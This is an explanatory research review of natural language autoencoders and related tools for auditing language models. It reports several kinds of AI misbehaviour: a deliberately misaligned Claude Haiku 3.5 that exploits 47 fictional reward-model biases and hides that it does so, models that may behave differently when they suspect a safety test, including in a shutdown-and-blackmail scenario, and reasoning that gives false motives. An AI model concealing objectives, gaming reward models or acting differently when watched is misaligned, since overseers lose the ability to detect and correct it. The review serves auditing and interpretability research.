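In both of those cases, researchers already had a strange response to investigate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether an NLA could help find the motive behind a model's behaviour when the model had learned to hide it. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had misaligned on purpose. Its training data included documents about a made-up Oxford study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

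The auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the root cause of the model's odd behaviours and list as many of them as it could. It could talk to the model, and in some runs it could also read NLA descriptions, look at features from a sparse autoencoder or search the training data. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. Noticing a behaviour, such as the one involving chocolate, wasn't enough to win, because the auditor had to establish that the model knew about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon.

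Without access to the training data, auditors with the NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Auditors without the NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for studying the model's internals. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found NLA descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias.

The NLA also raised the win rate when the auditor could search all of the training data, but it gave no benefit when the auditor could search only the documents from the first stage of training, which included the fake study. In those runs the auditor often searched for "reward model" and found the study almost immediately. Auditors with all the data did worse than those with only these documents, because they tended to assume that the problem had arisen in later training and looked there first.

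The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that auditors found. It mainly helped them connect a behaviour they had already noticed with the motive behind it.

The NLA may not have read its information from the activation. Its own training text didn't include the fake study, but the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, which had already learned about the study, so it could have drawn on that instead. However, NLAs trained on a later layer often named specific biases without mentioning reward models. If they started from the same model, as seems likely, the difference must have come at least partly from the activations. The source may not matter much for an audit, because the model did have the hidden objective. It would matter more to someone who wanted to know why the model gave one particular answer.

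The auditor with the NLA still failed at least 85% of the time without training data. The grading may also have helped the NLA somewhat, because the researchers adapted an earlier set of rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. But they made this change because the old rules had undervalued such evidence, and they checked the new rules against their own grading of 22 reports.

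### Reading more of the model

An NLA of this kind reads the activations from one layer at one token, so it can miss information that the model holds elsewhere. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried giving an NLA more activations to read. They studied Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and their standard NLA read its layer 24.

For six models that had learned to play Taboo, the standard NLA revealed the secret word more often when it received an activation from an earlier layer, even though it had trained only on layer 24. Bazzani and Mossing therefore gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers at once, while the reconstructor still rebuilt only the layer 24 activation. The new NLA revealed more of the secret words. It was also better at naming a concept that the researchers had inserted at layer 12, as expected, since it could now read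 that layer. On their other tests, it did about as well as the standard NLA or better.

They then added information from earlier tokens. A small attention layer weighted the activations from all the earlier tokens, as the self-driving car's controller weighted regions of an image, and combined them into one list. This helped the NLA to tell when an excerpt from a book was written, but made little difference otherwise. Giving the verbalizer the activations of 12 neighbouring tokens separately brought a similar gain, but the descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 tokens in a row from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. Such quotations may help the reconstructor, but a reader who already has the text learns nothing new from them.

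To reduce the cost of reading long transcripts, Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations over a window of w tokens:

$$\bar{h}^{(w)}(t) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=0}^{w-1}\frac{h(t-i)}{\lVert h(t-i)\rVert}$$

If activations are averaged over windows of 64 tokens, a 10,000-token transcript would need about 160 descriptions instead of 10,000. But anything present at only one token makes up just 1/64 of the average. In the Taboo models, the secret word was easiest to find at the start of the reply, so wider windows made the NLA less likely to reveal it. Averaging worked better when the information was spread over many tokens. In one test, Qwen3-8B invented a result because a tool it needed was broken. Descriptions were more likely to reveal the invention as the window grew, until the window became longer than the invented passage. Training an NLA partly on averaged activations improved its results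 with wide windows.

The improved NLA used the extra layers and earlier tokens, and its training ended with a short phase that rewarded true claims about the text. It beat the standard NLA on most of the tests.

Even the standard descriptions contained information that the target model didn't give when asked directly. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. With almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, it was more accurate when reading NLA descriptions of its own activations than when reading the text. This advantage may not hold for stronger models. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, which leaves less for an NLA to add.

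Longer training didn't always help. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 NLAs through 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. Scores on every test rose sharply in the first 100 rounds, but then they diverged:

| What the description should reveal | Scores after the first 100 rounds | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| A Taboo model's secret word; an inserted concept | Kept rising for most of the training | The NLA was still learning to report it |
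| Whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer; a blogger's age | Stayed about the same | The activations may contain little about it |
| The period of a book; the method used on a maths problem | Fell | Describing it may do little to help rebuild the activation |

Bazzani and Mossing suggest these reasons but haven't tested them directly. The falling scores are the most awkward result for the method because the reconstructions kept improving as those descriptions got worse, so a developer who tracked only FVE would have kept training.

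## Whether rebuilding an activation shows that its description is true

NLAs are trained on a score for how accurately an activation can be reconstructed from their description of it. Readers can use this score to decide which of an NLA's claims to believe only if an accurate reconstruction shows that the description is true. It may seem to, since a false description would presumably lead to the wrong activation, and Anthropic encouraged this reading when it announced NLAs as a method that "does speak for itself".

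### Identifying an activation without describing it

Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that it doesn't follow. Their argument has three premises:

1. The score compares the original activation with the rebuilt one. It doesn't compare the description with what the activation does in the model.
2. To get a good score, a description only has to identify the activation, by giving the reconstructor enough information to tell it from others.
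3. A description can identify an activation while giving a false account of what it does, or no account at all.

A good score therefore doesn't show that the account is true.

Šekrst and Geld illustrate this with a two-part description, in which the activation responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The part about the words may be enough to identify the activation, in which case deleting the part about bad news wouldn't lower the score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only if the new wording shifted the rebuilt activation. The part about bad news might instead improve the reconstruction. Even then, they argue, it raises the score by moving the rebuilt activation closer to the original, which a false claim could also do.

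In an extreme case, a pair of false descriptions can get a perfect score. Suppose the maze agent's activation is (1, 0) when a ghost is near and (0, 1) when none is, and each happens half the time. The NLA's two models have come to use two words as a private code:

| Situation | Activation | Description | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost near | (1, 0) | "Safe" | (1, 0) |
| No ghost near | (0, 1) | "Danger" | (0, 1) |

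The reconstruction error is 0. Always guessing the average activation, (0.5, 0.5), would give an error of 0.5, so the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0/0.5 = 1, the highest possible. Yet both descriptions are false, and further training wouldn't correct them, because using the words the right way round would give the same score.

The score can also ignore true information, as Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, point out. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be an arrow of length 1 pointing right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" is true and rules out half the possibilities. But the reconstructor has to give a single arrow u of length 1, and the lowest average error it can achieve is

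$$\min_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-u\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\lVert\mu\rVert$$

where μ is the average of all the activations h that fit the description. Left and right average to zero, and so do all four directions together. The lowest error is therefore 2 with or without the word "horizontal", and the verbalizer gains nothing by including it.

These examples prove only that a description can score high and be false. In real NLAs, the warm start and the KL penalty make a complete swap like that of "safe" and "danger" unlikely. Finding out how often NLA descriptions are false requires checking the descriptions themselves.

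### How many claims are true

Claims about the text that the target model was reading are the easiest to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract such claims from descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations and judge whether the text supported them. A substantial share were false, and this share stayed roughly constant during training even as the reconstructions improved.

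Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about details, such as names or quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. Most of the false claims were related to the text in this way. When the researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, claims in the description of the final token were more likely to be true if they had also appeared in the descriptions of earlier tokens.

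They then deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, it worsened more when they deleted true claims than when they deleted false ones. This is some evidence that more accurate descriptions tend to give better reconstructions, but the results were noisy, and the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

Šekrst and Geld read the same results differently. Deleting a false claim did more damage if the claim was related to the text than if it wasn't. They take this to show that the score depends on how close a claim's wording comes to the right activation, and that true claims do better only because they usually come closest. They also note that if the score favoured claims for being true, training should have made false ones rarer, but it didn't. That seems right, and it fits the result in *How robust are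 natural language autoencoders*, where an NLA that started from implausible statements kept writing them.

When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three small open models, a larger share of the claims went beyond the source text or contradicted it as the reconstructions improved. They also checked the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, and found that 76% to 93% of their claims were unsupported by the source text. These figures are probably higher than the share of false claims, because the text may not settle whether an unsupported claim is true. The different way of counting may also help explain why the share rose here but not in Anthropic's tests, though those tests also used different models and a different judge.

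The descriptions were still informative. Given only a description from one of the released NLAs, a language model could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. One description, from an NLA for the model Qwen2.5-7B, shows how a description can be informative and still get details wrong. The text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that a real name was being given, but offered three wrong names. It would help a reader guess the topic but mislead anyone who relied on it for the name.

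### How much the score depends on each claim

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured this dependence directly, using the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and ordinary web text. Reconstruction scored 0.84, on a scale where 0 is the score for a mismatched description and activation and 1 is perfect. A language model then rewrote each of 1,517 specific claims to state something else, leaving the rest of the description alone. For each claim c, Dingeto calculated

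$$\Delta\tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

where r̃(z) is the score for the original description and r̃(z_¬c) is the score after changing the claim. A claim counts as grounded if changing it lowers the score by more than a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, only 2.1% of the claims were grounded. The figure was 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% with a threshold of 0.10.

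These numbers mean little unless the editing changes only the claim. When Dingeto tried another language model as the editor, it often rewrote the words around a claim too, which made about seven times as many claims look grounded.

The figure of about 2% is a lower bound, because the reconstruction score isn't very sensitive. In a control test, a method based on the same score detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The verbalizer might well have read a claim from the activation even if changing that claim moved the score by less than the threshold. Some descriptions also repeat themselves, so the reconstructor may recover a changed detail from another sentence. The figure also doesn't mean that the other 98% of the claims were false, since a true claim can have no effect on the reconstruction.

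Dingeto's other measurements suggest why the details matter so little. Probes trained on the same activations recovered the general topic about three times as accurately as specific facts, though they recovered neither very well. Most of the details apparently could not be read from the activations, at least by methods of this kind, but the verbalizer filled them in anyway.

### Private codes in made-up stories

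It is hard to know what an activation contains when a model reads real text, so Dingeto trained small language models on made-up stories. Each story filled a template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto recorded the activation after the name, place and object had appeared but before the activity, and trained NLAs to describe it.

In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, but the description placed her at a market with a mirror and said she would go on to paint. It still scored 0.94. Changing any of the false words "market", "mirror" or "paint" lowered the score by 0.10 to 0.14, while changing "Mia", which was true, lowered it by only 0.01. "Paint" could not have described anything in the activation, because the story had not yet reached Mia's activity. The verbalizer and the reconstructor were using the words as signals, like "safe" and "danger" in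 the maze.

To check that the code was private, Dingeto scored the same descriptions with a second reconstructor that had not been trained on this NLA's output. For the details that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop wasn't just due to a worse reconstructor. Codes developed in all five runs with the standard method.

The stories probably made codes more likely than they would be in practice. The NLA learned to fill in every detail of the template, even those the activation couldn't contain, with only a handful of possible words for each. Since it had to write some word for the activity, it could just as easily write one that helped the reconstructor. An NLA for an ordinary model can more easily leave details out.

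### Do released NLAs use codes?

Rewording a description should break any code that depends on its exact wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their NLAs' descriptions, shuffled the bullet points and translated the text into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the effect didn't grow during training. Rewriting the descriptions to be coherent or cutting them to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but those changes also removed information.

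Dingeto found much the same with the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Change to the description | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase it | 0.75 |
| Mask the function words, such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask the content words | 0.04 |

The score depends mainly on the gist of the description, which is good evidence against a code based on exact wording. But a code could also use one meaning to stand for another. If the maze agent's reconstructor had learned to rebuild the ghost activation from "safe", "secure" or "out of danger", paraphrasing the description would not expose the code.

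Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, carried out a test that bears on swapped meanings. They used analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". For each one, they combined the activations for three of the words and gave the result to an NLA:

$$h(\text{king}) + h(\text{woman}) - h(\text{man})$$

If descriptions reflect the parts of an activation, this one should include "queen" and not "man". The researchers tried about 30,000 such combinations with each of the four released NLAs. At the best token position, the descriptions included the target word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never included the subtracted word.

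An NLA might mention "queen" just because the word is associated with "woman". So the researchers looked separately at analogies where the description of the third word alone never mentioned the target. The description of the combined activation still mentioned it 77% to 82% of the time. The NLAs had learned to describe only single activations, not combinations, and if they used "queen" as a code for something else, it would be unlikely to appear where it was the right answer. This is strong evidence that they use common words in their usual senses.

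Blasi Núñez and colleagues also subtracted a model's activations from those of a version trained to conceal a secret word. The NLAs' descriptions of the difference revealed the word for most of the models tested, even though the prompts were unrelated to it. But the NLAs often mentioned "book", and less often "song", whatever the secret word was, so a mention of either was much weaker evidence of the secret word.

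These tests show that an NLA can identify the concepts in an activation. But analogies between words can't test claims about what the model is doing with a concept, such as the part about softening bad news in Šekrst and Geld's example.

### Training for true descriptions

Developers could reward true claims directly. Bazzani and Mossing did this for 50 rounds at the end of training. A language model compared each description with the text and with four possible continuations of it, then scored the description's accuracy from 1 to 9. This score counted towards the verbalizer's reward. The claims about the text became substantially more accurate. The main drawback was that the NLA became worse at naming concepts that the researchers had inserted into the activations.

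An earlier attempt to penalise false claims throughout training had worked less well, because the NLA learned to avoid errors by being vague. For a text that ended in a list of music genres, the standard NLA described an indie music blog in Washington DC. The NLA trained for accuracy described a "music listing involving release or artist context", which is less likely to be wrong but gives the reader very little information.

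The forum post *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* describes a simpler reward, tested on one open model, that checked only for exact matches with the text. It reports that with this reward the NLA wrote fewer false names without losing the information needed for reconstruction.

Both rewards share the weakness of checking claims about a text the reader usually already has. Under Bazzani and Mossing's scoring rules, claims about the model's inner state don't affect the score. Training an NLA to be accurate about the text might also make it more accurate about the model, but their results can't show whether it does.

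Lek and colleagues changed the reconstructor's task instead. In their method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives a copy of the activation with random noise added, and uses the description to help remove the noise. The word "horizontal" is now worth including. If the noisy arrow points somewhere between right and up, the description rules out up. The descriptions were about as useful for answering questions as before, and fewer of their claims were unsupported:

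| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard method | With Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

That is an improvement, but most claims were still unsupported. The new reward doesn't measure whether claims are true either, so it's unclear why it helped. Lek and colleagues also caution that differences in how they ran the models make it hard to attribute the improvement to the new reward alone.

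No reward can make a verbalizer read a detail that the activation doesn't contain. Dingeto therefore trained the target model itself, with a method called RECAP. While the target model learns to predict text, small linear classifiers read its activations and try to predict facts that the developer has chosen, such as which of 64 common words appeared recently. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}}$$

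where w sets how much the classifiers' errors count. The target model can lower the second part of the loss by keeping the chosen facts easy to read from its activations.

This worked almost perfectly in the made-up stories, where new NLAs described the chosen details correctly nearly every time and no private codes appeared. The results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a small model trained on ordinary text. The NLA's claims that a word had appeared recently were right 44% of the time, compared with 6% without RECAP. In both cases, the reconstruction depended on many false words. A newly trained probe was more accurate about the chosen facts than the NLA's descriptions, so the probe is the better way to learn those facts. The probe also remained good at detecting false claims when an adversary edited the descriptions to get high scores.

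RECAP has to be part of the target model's training and stay there. When Dingeto trained Pythia-160M further without the classifiers, most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps. The method also guarantees only that the activation contains a fact, not that the model uses it. Finally, it needs correct answers to train on, which are easy to get for recent words but which nobody has for what a model believes about its situation.

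### "The model suspects a test"

Auditors would most like to know about such beliefs, because a model that recognises a safety test might behave better than in ordinary use, which would make the test misleading. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning didn't mention a test. But according to an NLA description, the model thought "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

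No transcript can confirm or refute that claim, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should make a model more or less suspicious and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly. For each transcript, they took descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's responses, and counted the transcript as showing awareness if a language model judged that at least one description referred to being evaluated.

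They changed the model's situation in three ways:

- **Tests and real use.** More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested in what it wrote. Among 50 transcripts of real coding work, only two counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
- **Steering.** The researchers calculated how the model's activations differed between a prompt stating that it was being tested and a similar prompt that didn't. Adding this difference to the activations made the descriptions mention evaluation more often in all six evaluations tried, and subtracting it made them mention it less.
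- **Realism.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for instance, became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted to identify it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every evaluation, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

The low rate for real coding work suggests that the descriptions very rarely mentioned an evaluation by mistake. If one in a hundred had done so, and the mistakes were independent, about 40% of transcripts would have counted as aware. Rates were also low for real conversations that Anthropic had flagged as harmful, so the descriptions weren't mentioning evaluations simply because a request was harmful.

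The results are good evidence that Opus 4.6's activations contain something that differs between tests and real use, and that the NLA detects it even when the model doesn't mention it. They don't show how strongly the model suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a measured awareness of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time. In the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model stated it outright, partly because the 50 tokens sampled were a small part of a long response. But the descriptions didn't mention the model's suspicion even right next to the words where the model voiced it.

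Šekrst and Geld accept that some state of the model tracks the difference, but argue that nothing shows that this state is a belief about being tested. It could represent how artificial the prompt looks, or the usual format of a benchmark. Making a prompt more realistic changes both its format and any reason for suspicion, so a model that recognised only the format would give the same result. Some of the descriptions fit this reading. For example, one description on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, was that the text was consistent with that benchmark's format.

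The steering result has a similar weakness. The researchers made the steering direction from a prompt about testing, so it may represent only the topic of testing. NLAs can name topics that researchers insert into activations, so their descriptions could mention testing even if steering did not change what the model believes.

Or the verbalizer might do some reasoning of its own, as an activation oracle can, and infer from "exam format" that someone is running a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is less likely than if they asked the target model afterwards, because the verbalizer sees only one activation, not the whole conversation. They also suggest that the verbalizer may be honest where the target model wouldn't be, because training rewards it for conveying everything in the activation. But as Šekrst and Geld reply, a description that conveyed everything in an activation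 would identify it perfectly without showing what the activation does.

An experiment could separate some of these readings by varying format and suspicion independently. For example, one prompt could be from a student who pastes in a real exam question and explains that it is homework. Another could be a safety test written as a casual chat with one suspicious detail. If the descriptions mentioned evaluation for the homework prompt but not for the chat, they would be tracking format.

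Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating NLA descriptions as hypotheses and confirming them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld object that this safeguard is weakest where auditors need it most, because a model in real use has no known hidden motive to compare a description with. They propose that developers publish how often an NLA's checkable claims are false, and treat this as the minimum error rate for claims about the model's thinking. Publishing the rate would help, but claims about the model's thinking may be false less often than that. Many of the false claims about texts concern details such as names. NLAs get themes right more often, and a claim such as "the model suspects a test" is closer to a theme.

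## Whether the explanation predicts what would change the decision

A description of an activation can be true without explaining the decision. The maze agent that always turns left may have the ghost's position in its activations, and an NLA may describe that position correctly, yet moving the ghost wouldn't change the turn. A model represents information if its activations contain it, and relies on that information if changing it would change the decision. (Decisions with a backup cause, like some of the stricter bank's refusals, are an exception, because removing one cause leaves the decision the same.) Even an accurate reading of activations is direct evidence only of what the model represents.

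An explanation of what a model relies on should help a reader predict what the model will do when its input changes. In 2023 Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed measuring how well explanations do this, a property they called counterfactual simulatability. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode. Someone who is told this can predict that clearing a late payment won't help and that moving to another area will. Someone who is told the reasons were low income and a late payment will probably get both predictions wrong.

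Readers can predict a good deal without any explanation, so the measure needs a comparison:

$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

A faithful explanation can therefore have a gain of zero if the reader learns nothing new from it, and the same explanation may help one reader but not another. The advantage is that researchers don't need a list of correct explanations. They only have to alter the input and observe what the model does.

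### Hints, edits and patched activations

In the most common test of this kind, researchers plant a hint in the prompt, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, then remove it and run the model again. If the answer changes, the hint mattered, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Models have often followed such hints without mentioning them. But the test covers one known cause and one kind of behaviour, and success at it may not carry over to other cases. Hase and Potts's method for training more faithful reasoning gained 35 percentage points with planted hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

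Another test inserts an adjective or adverb into the input at random until the model's answer changes, then checks whether the explanation mentions the new word. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, object that this looks only for the word itself and ignores meaning. In their version of the test, a model also counts as faithful if its answer doesn't change, so a model whose answers rarely change can score well regardless of its explanations.

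Yeo and colleagues preferred to look inside the model with activation patching, which takes three runs. The clean run uses the original question. The corrupted run replaces a few words so that a different answer becomes correct. The patched run repeats the corrupted one, but with a single activation copied in from the clean run. The effect of the activation at token i and layer l is the probability that the copy restores:

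$$C_{i,l} = p_{\text{patched}(i,l)}(y) - p_{\text{corrupted}}(y)$$

Repeating this for every token and layer gives a grid of effects. The researchers made one grid with y as the model's answer and another with y as its explanation, and scored faithfulness by how similar the two grids were.

This score measures how much the answer and the explanation depend on the same places in the network, but it doesn't test whether the explanation is true. A model might refuse a loan because of the applicant's postcode and write "low income" whenever that postcode appears. Both outputs would depend on the activations at the postcode, so the false explanation would score well.

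Yeo and colleagues compared their score with the edit test and with an older score, CC-SHAP, which compares SHAP values for the answer with SHAP values for the explanation. They used six versions of Google's Gemma 2 model. These are the results for three of them on commonsense questions, with higher scores meaning more faithful:

| Model | Edit test | CC-SHAP | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|---|
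| 2 billion parameters, not tuned for chat | 14 | 62 | 13 |
| 9 billion, tuned for chat | 57 | 89 | 39 |
| 27 billion, tuned for chat | 59 | 15 | 37 |

Of the six models, the largest chat model ranked first on the edit test, last on CC-SHAP and second on activation patching. Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, had found a similar problem in models that answer questions about images. Ambsdorf adapted sufficiency and comprehensiveness to written explanations, and found that neither necessarily correlated with the similarity between the attributions for the answer and those for the explanation.

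### Why tests rank the same explanations differently

Some of this disagreement could be measurement error, but two tests can also disagree when both work perfectly. Suppose another bank adds 0.4 to an applicant's risk for a listed postcode, 0.1 for a late payment, and a further 0.5 if the applicant has both a late payment and a low income. An applicant with all three has a risk of 1.0. The bank's software offers one reason, and two candidates are available:

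| Explanation | Risk with only that input | Risk without that input |
|---|---|---|
| "Postcode" | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| "Late payment" | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A sufficiency test ranks "postcode" above "late payment", because the postcode alone preserves more of the predicted risk. A comprehensiveness test reverses the order, because removing the late payment lowers that risk further. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call two tests rank-non-equivalent if they rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders for at least one decision. They prove that any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity are rank-non-equivalent. Infidelity treats attribution scores as numerical predictions of how the output will change.

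Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to three choices made by whoever designs a test: what the explanation implies about the model, which altered inputs to compare with the original, and how to combine the results. In the example, "postcode" means in one test that the postcode is enough to produce a high risk, and in the other that the risk would be much lower without it. Requiring the explanation to describe the model accurately doesn't settle which reading is right. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the answer has to depend on what the explanation is used for, as far as the question can be settled at all.

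Their case is the notice that American lenders must send when they turn someone down, which has to list the "principal reasons". They examined one bank's proposed procedure for choosing these reasons, and found that the legal setting supported some of its choices and left others open. In the example above, if the bank refuses at 0.5 or above, the applicant would get the loan after clearing the late payment (0.4) but not after moving house (0.6). If the purpose is to help someone who plans to apply again, "late payment" is the better reason, even though the sufficiency test ranks it lower.

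Faithfulness tests disagree often enough for the choice of test to matter. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents, reports that several faithfulness scores correlated moderately, but two showed no correlation with the rest. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) applied two tests to explanations that language models wrote of their own answers, and found that the tests could disagree substantially. They used the tests to choose which explanations to include as examples in a prompt, so the choice of test changed which explanations they selected and how much those helped.

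### Finding causes that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, wanted to test explanations on unexpected behaviour from ordinary use. In August 2026 they released CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which finds such behaviour and looks for its causes in four steps:

1. The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
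2. Claude Opus 4.6 screens the answers for something unexpected that happens in at least 30% of them. It writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour, which stays the same from then on.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways to find out what drives the behaviour. After each edit the model answers another 30 times, and a separate language model applies the yes-or-no question to every answer.
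4. A language-model judge rates how well these experiments support the agent's explanation. For the evaluation data, the researchers kept investigations that scored at least 8 out of 10.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and then adds min, so the result can exceed max. For example, randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed max and min to a and b and changed nothing else, Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 answers.

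Other edits helped to narrow down the cause:

| Edit | Answers that misstate the range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% |
| Rename them to multiplier and offset | 10% |
| Rename them to range and offset | 20% |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% |
| Remove all the surrounding code | 93% |
| Add a comment on what each one does | 73% |
| Ask the model to look for bugs | 43% |

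The agent concluded that the names misled the model, and the table supports this well, since the error became more common as the names sounded more like limits. But the agent also rejected the idea that Gemma was avoiding any mention of a bug, even though asking for bugs halved the error rate. Perhaps the request only made the model more careful. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the agent's explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, so they use the measured effects of the edits as the correct answers instead.

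From each investigation they took up to four claims, each stating that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The size of the change is

$$\Delta = |\,p_{\text{edited}} - p_{\text{original}}\,|$$

where each p is the share of answers that show the behaviour. A claim counts as true if Δ is at least 50 points and false if it is at most 15. Renaming the parameters to a and b gives 87 − 3, or about 83 points before rounding, so that claim is true. Removing the surrounding code gives about 6 points, so that claim is false. Asking for bugs falls in between, and the researchers would leave it out.

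The gap between 15 and 50 points guards against chance. With 30 answers, the standard error is about 9 points for a rate near 50% and about 13 points for the difference between two such rates. A measured change of 15 points could therefore easily be noise, while a change of 50 points almost certainly isn't. The false claims are still hard to recognize as false just by reading them, because the agent considered every one of those edits worth trying.

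Finally, the researchers removed claims whose mechanism was vague, whose edit changed several things at once, or whose effect didn't recur on a second attempt. They didn't expect anyone to predict, for instance, that a small rewording would change a character's name from Sarah to Anna. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B and 1,497 about a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

CHIVE also found models giving plausible but wrong reasons in their written reasoning. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, and it picked *Phineas and Ferb* all 30 times. Its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. But the show was also first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model picked it only 4 times out of 30.

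### Three tools that added nothing to the transcript

Karvonen and colleagues then used the claims to test tools for reading activations. As the predictor, Claude Opus 4.8 read the transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In other runs, it could also use one of the tools up to five times per claim. It asked the activation oracle its own questions about a passage. With an NLA, it chose up to 32 tokens at a time and received a description of the activation at each.

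The third tool was a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large set of features and rebuilds each activation as a sum of only a few of them:

$$h \approx \sum_k a_k d_k, \qquad \text{with most } a_k = 0$$

Here d_k is a list of numbers that stands for feature k, and a_k is how active that feature is. Researchers or language models label each feature by looking at the texts where it is most active. The predictor received the labels of the 15 most active features at each token it chose.

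None of the tools helped. The scores below are AUCs for the claims about Gemma, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers repeated the test with models from two other companies as predictors, in case Claude was bad at using the tools.

| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
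| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

The differences are tiny for Claude and GPT-5.5, but the NLA and the sparse autoencoder made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools also didn't help with Qwen3-8B, or when the researchers allowed more tool calls, dropped the filters, or had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the predictor's instructions. This is strong evidence that the tools, as of mid-2026, didn't help good readers predict the effects of such edits.

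To see why, Karvonen and colleagues looked at 479 claims whose edit changed the behaviour. The NLA's descriptions almost always covered both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 3 claims (0.6%). Searching the descriptions for every token in the transcript raised the figure only to 1.2%, so choosing better tokens would hardly have helped.

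Weaker clues were common. At least one description supported the claimed cause for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. The frequency of these clues separated true claims from false ones with an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the predictor that read only the transcript. Adding the clues to that predictor's estimates raised its score by 0.001, which suggests that the NLA's descriptions mostly repeated what a careful reader could already work out from the transcript.

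The predictor did use the tools. When the NLA changed the predictor's answer, the new answer was usually that the edit wouldn't matter, presumably because the descriptions gave no sign that it would. Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on the false ones.

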